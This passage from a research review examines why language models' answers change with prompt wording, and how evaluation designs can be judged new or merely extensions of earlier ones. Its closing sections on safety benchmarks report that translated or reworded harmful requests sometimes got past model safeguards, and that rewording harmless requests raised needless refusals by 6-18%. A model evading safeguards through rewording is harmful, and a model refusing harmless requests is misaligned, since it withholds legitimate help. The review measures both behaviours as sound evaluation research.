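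The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image states to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language-model states cannot have been scaled this way, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, as they commonly do in language models, the distance between them can grow even when they point in more similar directions.

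Another problem is that the templates end differently. Some end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next word, while others end with the last option, after which a reply could start in many ways. The model's states at the end of two such prompts should differ, even if it would choose the same option after both. This may also explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next word's score than the question did.

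To test whether the distance causes the difference in probability, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's state with the other's at a chosen layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. The table shows the average results for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC Challenge.

| Point of replacement | Difference in log probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
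| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

All 11 models showed the same pattern on four benchmarks. The experiment confirms that the hidden states carry the difference between prompts, but is weaker evidence that their spreading apart is the underlying cause. Replacing a state gives the later layers much of the other prompt's computation, so it would probably bring the outputs closer even if the two prompts contained different questions. Liu and Chu also found that models with a higher limit tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore than others in their family, but each family had only two or three models.

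### Unfamiliar wording

In Liu and Chu's tests, typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. Liu and Chu suggest that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the role of unfamiliarity more directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Earlier researchers had found that a simple classifier, called a probe, can often predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues checked whether this signal weakens as statements look less like the training data.

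They altered statements from four datasets with typos, extra punctuation, negation, machine translation and the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then trained and tested a new probe on each altered set. A probe trained only on the originals might have failed because the signal had moved, not because it had weakened. To measure unfamiliarity, they used perplexity,

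perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words)],

where N is the number of words or pieces of words. It is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty, and 100 if it gives each word a 1% chance. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, statements with high perplexity did contain rarer sequences of words.

A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the simplest dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's score was at least 0.96 for the original statements and fell as perplexity rose. Scores for most of the ten models fell at similar rates, though Gemma 3 4B's barely fell. With a trained probe, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell fastest. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger models' performance declined slightly less, so the effect of size depends on the method.

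Some results don't fit the explanation. Translation into French and Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it weakened the signal more than the other changes did. The signal also wasn't consistently more fragile on unfamiliar topics. It held up well on electrical engineering questions, which had relatively high perplexity, but weakened sharply on American history, a more familiar topic. Typos make a statement both rarer and harder to read, and the study can't separate those effects. It did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate ones that are unfamiliar enough but keep the meaning. Its results are therefore more relevant to Brittlebench's damaged text than to studies that paraphrase an instruction.

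### The same answer by a different route

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined whether a model combines the words of a question in the same way under different templates. They masked the words of the question and its options in every possible combination. For each combination they recorded a score, v = log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct answer. The interaction effect of a set of words S is

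I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum covers every subset T of S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the effect of the pair is v(both) − v("green") − v("hand") + v(neither). If these scores are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the effect is 1.2, which is what the two words contribute together beyond their separate contributions.

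To compare two templates, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each important effect by its average size:

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2].

This measure is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Across 50 open models, the average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, even though the templates differed only in details such as capitals and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important effects changed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects changed sign or grew or shrank by at least a factor of two.

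An answer can therefore stay stable while the effects of individual words and groups of words change a lot, but the measure exaggerates these changes. One effect in the paper almost disappears, going from 0.5175 to −0.0594, yet its change gets the maximum score of 2, the same as a full reversal. The effects of large groups of words were the least stable, which may be partly due to the formula. It combines 1,024 scores for a group of ten words, so small changes in each can add up.

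Comparisons between models are more informative about causes. Sensitivity was lower in chat models than in the base models they came from, and lower in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their parts, possibly because a new template changes which parts they use. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered sensitivity considerably, and further examples helped less. This fits the format-habit explanation, because a single example shows the layout but teaches the model very little about the subject.

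### Corrections when the model answers

How a successful remedy works is a clue to the cause. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five remedies on eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The study used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten layouts, and compared the spread in results across layouts with that of an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

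| Remedy | What it changes | Models with a clearly smaller spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of items | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over several layouts | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains the model on the same content in several layouts | 1 of 8 |

A fourth remedy penalises answers whose probability moves when random words change, and its labels ranked last in quality. The fifth added a penalty for inconsistent outputs to the fine-tuning and gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning alone.

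Batch calibration is the most revealing. Its corrected score for answer y to item x is

log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over the batch.

If a layout adds the same amount to the log probability of "yes" on every item, that amount appears in both terms and cancels. The method can't correct a layout that raises "yes" on some items and lowers it on others, so its success suggests that much of layout's effect is a general shift towards particular answers, as the format-habit explanation predicts. Accuracy also rose for all eight models.

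Batch calibration ranked ahead of the ordinary prompt on balanced data but behind it when 90% of the items had the same correct answer. The method corrected for the real imbalance as if it were a bias.

Averaging over prompt layouts is useful, but it reduces variation whatever the source, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. On ten tasks, taking a majority vote over several layouts cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had spreads of 16 to 19 points on the same tasks without voting.

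Seleznyov and colleagues also compared models' written answers with the options to which they gave the highest probability. Across layouts, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was typically 16 points for written answers and 1.5 points for highest-probability options. Accuracy varied more with written answers for all eight models. Hua and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their judge accepted any form of a correct answer, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match the key exactly. The layout apparently changed the form of Gemma's replies but had little effect on which option it preferred.

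### Training on many templates

In that study, fine-tuning on varied layouts greatly raised accuracy but rarely made it steadier. New combinations of familiar layout features did little harm, but fine-tuning had added little stability for them to undo. When the training data came from a different source, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, got better results with templates that differed in wording as well as layout. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose task types and templates did not appear in training. They scored replies with Rouge-L, which measures how closely the sequence of words matches the reference answer. Compared with training on one template per dataset, training on several, with only one in each batch, raised the worst template's score from 0.210 to 0.363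 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. However, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance under every method, and several methods lowered the worst template's score for Llama 3.1 8B.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested CoIN, a training method that pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together, in line with Liu and Chu's theory. It rarely did better than training on varied templates, apparently because it adjusts the states after the correct answer has been added to the prompt. At that point, it separated equivalent prompts from different ones far better than any other method, but the advantage nearly vanished at the end of the prompt itself, where the model has to choose an answer. The result doesn't refute the theory, because the relevant states hardly moved. PPCL, which penalises differences in output probabilities, made the Llama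 models more consistent on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

Sadrieh's thesis examines why ordinary training on many templates achieves so little. Each training step raises or lowers the model's weights, the numbers it learns. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced adjustments in opposite directions. These conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording. However, if the directions for five templates were random, 94% of weights would have a conflict, so 57% indicates substantial agreement. Averaging the adjustments across templates reduced their size by only about a fifth.

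Sadrieh then changed how training combines the templates. For each weight, the new method finds the direction, up or down, with the most total support and averages only the adjustments in that direction. On the two small models, this nearly halved the variance of an item's score across templates (a drop of almost 30% in standard deviation), with little loss of accuracy. The test again used unseen tasks and templates, but did not include typos or other damage. The method did not work on Llama 3.1 8B, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights.

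This is fairly good evidence that learned habits cause some of the instability, because the change affected how the model learned from its templates rather than its knowledge of the test tasks.

### Training on several answer formats

In the item-matched experiment by Liu and colleagues, extra multiple-choice training left the share of items that GLM4-9B solved in every format at 12.1%. The share rose to 17.0% when 30% of the training questions appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice, and to 17.8% when the researchers chose that 30% from the questions on which the model had been least consistent. The number of training examples was the same, so the gain came from the variety of formats rather than extra practice. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 6.7% to 13.4% when every question appeared in all formats, compared with 6.8% after multiple-choice training alone.

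Some of this gain comes from better performance in the hardest format. With full training, GLM4-9B's score on fill-in-the-blank items rose from 24.8% to 32.5%, so more items could be correct in all four formats. But its answers also became more consistent. Of the items it solved in the fill-in-the-blank format, the share it also solved in the other three rose from 49% to 60%.

The test used new questions but no new formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false. Training on multiple choice alone produced larger gains on multiple choice and true/false. Training on several formats thus teaches a model to handle those formats, but there is little sign yet that it makes the model more resistant to changes in presentation generally.

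### How the explanations fit together

The format-habit explanation has the best support for changes of layout, with evidence from batch calibration and the training experiments. It is compatible with Sadrieh's finding that a template's effect depends heavily on the item. That pattern can also arise when a template favours "yes" across all items, because accuracy then rises on items where "yes" is correct and falls on items where "no" is correct.

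Near-ties help determine which answers change under such a push, so the two explanations are compatible. Near-ties alone can't explain why batch calibration works, because subtracting an average would not remove unrelated shifts on individual items. Unfamiliar wording plausibly causes the losses from typos and other damage, and it may create near-ties there by shrinking the lead of the model's preferred answer. There is only weak evidence that unfamiliar wording matters for ordinary paraphrases.

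A more decisive test would record the top option's lead over the second for the same items under many templates, along with each prompt's perplexity. Similar shifts across items would suggest format habits, and leads that shrink as perplexity rises would suggest that unfamiliar wording is the cause. If the shifts were small and followed neither pattern, near-ties would be the better explanation. Researchers could run this test on the best open models, which give access to the probabilities it requires and are far larger than most of the models in these experiments.

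## How to tell a new evaluation design from another perturbation study

Two perturbation studies can use different models, topics and rewordings and still measure the same thing. Two others can look alike but support different conclusions, because only one of them repeated the identical prompt or put the same questions to people. Eight questions make such differences easier to see:

- What does the researcher change?
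- What is the right response to the change?
- How does the researcher know that the meaning stayed the same?
- How does the researcher choose the variants?
- What is the control?
- How does the researcher read the output?
- Does the analysis compare items, templates or something else?
- Which conclusion could the result overturn?

People can also serve as a control. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming an emotion. Each person saw only one version of a task's instructions and so, unlike participants in Moore and colleagues' paraphrase test, could not remember an earlier answer. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than models, while a new set of labels affected both.

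| Study | What changes | Right response | Check on meaning | Choice of variants | Control | Output | Unit | Conclusion it could overturn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout | Same answer | Grammar changes only layout | Search for best and worst | Same items and examples | Partly option probabilities | Template | One layout gives a representative score |
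| Ok and colleagues | Option order | Same option | Wording untouched | Every rotation | Identical prompt repeated | Answer letter | Question | The chosen option reflects its content |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Wording of opinion questions | Same answer | People checked paraphrases | Five per question | Deterministic settings | Yes, no or neither | Question | A stated opinion does not depend on wording |
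| Romanou and colleagues | Spelling, padding, context, wording | Same answer | Language model and experts | List of 15 | Original prompt, run once | Letter in a tag | Item | Models keep their rank |
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | Template and marking | Same verdict | Same question throughout | 12 templates | 10,800 human marks | Usual scoring or judge | Template | Low scores mean wrong answers |
| Li and colleagues | Instructions to people and models | People and models shift alike | Neutral and sensitive changes kept apart | Planned list | Human annotators | Spread of labels | Text | Only models are sensitive to wording |
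| Mamaev and colleagues | Definition | New label where rules differ | Paraphrases keep the rule | Published definitions | Paraphrase and repeat floors | One of three labels | Pair of definitions | Models label by their own notion |
| Mishra and colleagues | Definitions, labels of examples | Label the definition now has | Definition text untouched | Random rearrangements | Crossed arrangements | Named label | Text | Accuracy shows that models follow the codebook |

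Researchers disagree about how much a variant may change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a strict rule for splitting variance into parts: the variants must keep the same task or marking rules, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Under this rule, asking for JSON instead of plain text, which Bogavelli and colleagues count as a perturbation, is a separate factor rather than a rewording.

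### A test for novelty

A useful test for a new design is whether it identifies a quantity that existing designs could not, however many models, items or variants they added. A design identifies a quantity if unlimited data from it would be enough to work that quantity out.

The idea of an identification problem comes from economics. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. More data of the same kind reduces a statistical problem but can't solve an identification problem, which requires either a different kind of data or a stronger assumption.

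Suppose two models receive risky requests, each in several wordings, and either refuse or answer. Both respond predictably to 76% of the requests. On the other 24%, model X's response depends entirely on the wording. It always refuses half of the wordings and always answers the other half, with no pattern across requests in which wordings it refuses. Model Y has an even chance of refusing these requests each time, whatever the wording.

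If the researcher runs every prompt once, any two wordings get different responses on about 12% of requests for both models. More requests wouldn't change that rate, and more wordings wouldn't help because each one comes with a fresh run. Running the identical prompt twice shows that X has a repeat floor of zero and Y has one of 12%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model, where a single run of each prompt can't measure the noise between runs, and uses three runs. An assumption can sometimes replace the extra data. For example, Mamaev and colleagues assumed a repeat floor of zero for two models.

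The codebook experiments by Mishra and colleagues solve another identification problem. In an ordinary labelling prompt, the label's name, its definition and the solved examples all point to the same answer, so correct labels, however many, can't show which of them the model used. The experiments reassign the definitions so that these cues no longer all point to the same answer, and the model's choice can then show which it used.

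In the same study, adding similar labelled texts to the prompt raised accuracy. To test whether this was because the model was applying the codebook better, the researchers added a second control, which took the most common label among those same texts without using a language model. On the two datasets with large gains, this rule achieved 74–93% of the improvement.

One can test a proposed design by describing two models for which the research question has different answers. The design is new if it would give different results for the two models where existing designs would give the same results at any sample size.

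A study that applies an existing design to a new domain extends that design, even though it produces a new number. Alkaeed was the first to measure GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses to reworded medical questions, but an existing design would have produced that number if someone had applied it to medical questions. Studies that test newer models or longer lists of typos also extend known designs.

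A new index doesn't amount to a new evaluation design if researchers could compute it from the answers they had already recorded. Chatterjee and colleagues' POSIX does qualify, at least compared with studies that record only answers, because it uses probabilities and so detects when an answer becomes less probable even though it stays the same.

### What researchers claim about their own novelty

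Romanou and colleagues compare Brittlebench with 11 earlier works in a table of features, and only Brittlebench has an entry in every column. Mizrahi and colleagues get no tick for paraphrasing, although the Brittlebench paper's introduction cites them for paraphrased instructions. This is probably because the table has a separate column for changes to instructions, where they do get a tick. That column doesn't explain why Cao and colleagues get no tick for paraphrasing, since they reworded the queries and the Brittlebench paper says so. If one column covered the rewording of any part of the prompt, both works would have a tick and Brittlebench would look less unusual.

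Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore, from 2024, is a fixed multiple of Brittlebench's prompt variance when the number of prompts is the same, although Brittlebench also says that no principled framework exists for measuring how much variation comes from the prompt and how much from task difficulty. Brittlebench ran each prompt once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from chance either. By the test above, it extends known designs, and its main contribution is breadth, including coverage of two commercial models.

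The course participants who tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically compared kinds of prompt change to see which affect alignment tests most. Their claim covers only alignment tests. Habba and colleagues had already compared kinds of change on benchmarks, and Rupprecht and colleagues on survey questions. Whether the claim holds for alignment tests depends on what counts as one, because *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, had already rewritten 440 of these requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages.

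Some claims of novelty rest on a new interpretation of an existing measure. *Position* (2025) acknowledges that earlier work had shown how much answers vary with phrasing, and presents the variation as a problem of inconsistent inference, which may be a useful interpretation. Its measure is the score on a question's original phrasing minus the average score over its rewordings. This isn't new, because Mizrahi and colleagues had already compared original instructions with the average of their paraphrases.

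Li and colleagues write that they know of only one earlier study, by Tjuatja and colleagues, that relates variation in models to variation in people, but Moore and colleagues had also given people paraphrased questions. Webson, Loo and colleagues had tested people on irrelevant instructions in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people reliably ignore the instructions and do the underlying task well. This changes how to read Webson and Pavlick's earlier finding that models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates, since people cope with such instructions too.

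Mamaev and colleagues have a stronger claim to a new design, although parts of it also have precedents. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three models with different definitions of hate speech in the prompts. In 2024, Halterman and Keith swapped labels and checked whether the order of a codebook's categories affected the answers, two years before He and colleagues reversed a codebook. Mamaev and colleagues add the paraphrase floor, which controls for wording.

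The floor is only a rough control, because it depends on which definition is paraphrased. For Claude Sonnet 5, rewording ACLED's definition of a protest changed 16.5% of labels, while rewording MMPD's changed 7.6%. Protest is also the only concept with more than one paraphrased definition.

### A worked example: rewording 1,000 safety questions

Suppose a team plans to take 1,000 requests that a model should refuse, reword each in five ways and run all the versions on five newly released models. It will report how often the response changes between safe and unsafe.

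This proposal has several precedents besides SORRY-Bench. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used five paraphrases of each of its harmless requests to find cases where a model accepts one wording and refuses another. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put goals ahead of safety, includes a check in which paraphrasing changed scores by at most about 5 points.

The closest precedent is *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026). They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

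If the true rate of changed answers is 9%, using 1,000 requests instead of 370 shrinks the 95% margin of error from about 2.9 percentage points to 1.8. But if half of those changes are due to chance, both samples overstate the effect of wording equally.

Adding questions can also do little to improve comparisons between models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) calculates how reliably a measurement distinguishes models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one prompt wrapper and one sample of questions, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. The team might therefore gain more from adding wrappers than from adding questions, though it would still be using a known design.

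| Addition | Question it would help to answer |
| --- | --- |
| More requests, models or typos | The original question, more precisely or more widely |
| Repeats of the same prompt | How many changes come from wording and not chance? |
| A rival definition of "unsafe", with paraphrases | How much does the result depend on what counts as unsafe? |
| A crossed design | How much comes from the request, the judge's instruction and their combination? |
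| A human baseline | Do responses change mainly where people also disagree? |

Zhou and colleagues ran the original requests five times on two of their models with the temperature at zero. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of repeats, but neither model gave an unsafe reply to a request it had first handled safely, so chance can't explain the changes they found in those two models. They did not run repeats on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest share of newly unsafe replies. The team could improve on this by running every prompt twice on all its models. Cutting the requests from 1,000 to 500 would keep the total at the 30,000 replies originally planned.

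Even with repeats, researchers still have to choose how to summarise the results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behaviour, because more requests get an unsafe reply in at least one of the five forms than in the original alone. That count can't be lower than the original's, because the original is one of the five. The average over all five forms is lower than the original figure for three of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.2% against 14.9%). Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning, because the judge found that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent.

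A set of harmless requests would also help. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 of these, the models newly refused 6–18%. Rewording therefore seems to make both refusals and compliance less stable, though the harmless and harmful requests covered different topics.

The team could define an unsafe reply narrowly, as one that gives usable harmful information, or broadly, as any reply that isn't a refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' results for the original requests, DeepSeek-V3 looks least safe under the narrow definition (18.9% unsafe replies, against 14.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but Gemini looks least safe under the broad one (28.6%, against 22.7% for DeepSeek-V3).

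Judges can be very sensitive to wording, so the team would also have to paraphrase each definition and measure how much the results change. Otherwise, it could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the definition. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among instructions with the same role and procedure, the share differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

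Zhang had no human labels to show which instruction was right, and argues that the results show that benchmarks are under-specified rather than inaccurate. The breakdown by topic supports this, because the judge's rate of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 for any other topic. The definition is probably too vague about copyright.

A crossed design pairs every version of a request with every version of the judge's instruction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that rerunning one judging prompt measures only the judge's random variation. It proposes scoring each of 210 responses under three wordings of the instruction. In simulations, this recovers the effect of wording on average.

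A second experiment by Zhang shows the problem with leaving out combinations of judge and instructions. It used three judges but gave each different instructions. GLM-5 called the most replies harmful, but it also received all the instructions from the set that had produced the highest rates with the single judge. As Zhang acknowledges, GLM-5's higher rate could therefore come from the model, its instructions or both.

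The team could add a human baseline by asking people to mark which requests and replies they consider borderline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did something similar for text labelling, comparing texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which at least one differed. Changing the prompt generally changed a model's labels more often on the texts that divided the coders, although the pattern varied by model. If the team found the same for safety requests, a clearer definition might help more than further training. The problem would lie with the models if they changed their responses to requests that everyone considers clear.

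### Whether the benchmark measures what it claims to

All of this leaves open whether the 1,000 questions measure safety. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers intend. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the review gives harmlessness as an example. Only 16.0% of all the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of papers.

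Under their checklist, new benchmarks should include items that test known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to rewording. A rewording test is therefore a routine quality check for a benchmark, but it addresses only one threat to validity. A safety test could give the same score under every wording and still measure how readily a model refuses anything that sounds dangerous, instead of safety. Including harmless requests and rival definitions would help to detect this.

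### The value of studies that aren't new

A study that fails the test for novelty can still be worth doing, because models change quickly and old results may not hold. Earlier studies found that translating harmful requests got past models' safeguards, but in Zhou and colleagues' study, translation into Chinese reliably increased unsafe replies in only one of five models. They attribute the difference both to safer models and to their own check that the translations kept the harmful intent. Nobody could have learned this from the old results, though it is not an exact replication because the earlier studies used other languages.

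Testing many prompt changes is also useful in practice, because a developer who wants to know which ones to guard against needs a long list, tested on the models that people use. A new design can also produce weak evidence if the study is small, as in Mishra and colleagues' test of reassigned definitions on a 70-billion-parameter model. Running that test on more texts and rearrangements would add nothing new by the standard proposed here, but it would make the result much more reliable.

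A study can be new without being good. Bean and colleagues included only benchmarks that were new or substantially modified, and nearly all the papers had a weakness in at least one area. A study of how flip rates depend on the day of the week would probably also be new, but not useful.

The test is better for judging what a study can conclude than for deciding whether to fund it. If a developer has to decide next month whether to release one of the five models, the plain version of the 1,000-question proposal may be the right choice. The team should then call it a replication and reuse Zhou and colleagues' requests, rewordings and judge, so that the results can be compared with the old ones. If the team used its own rewordings and a different judge, it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the newer models or from those changes.
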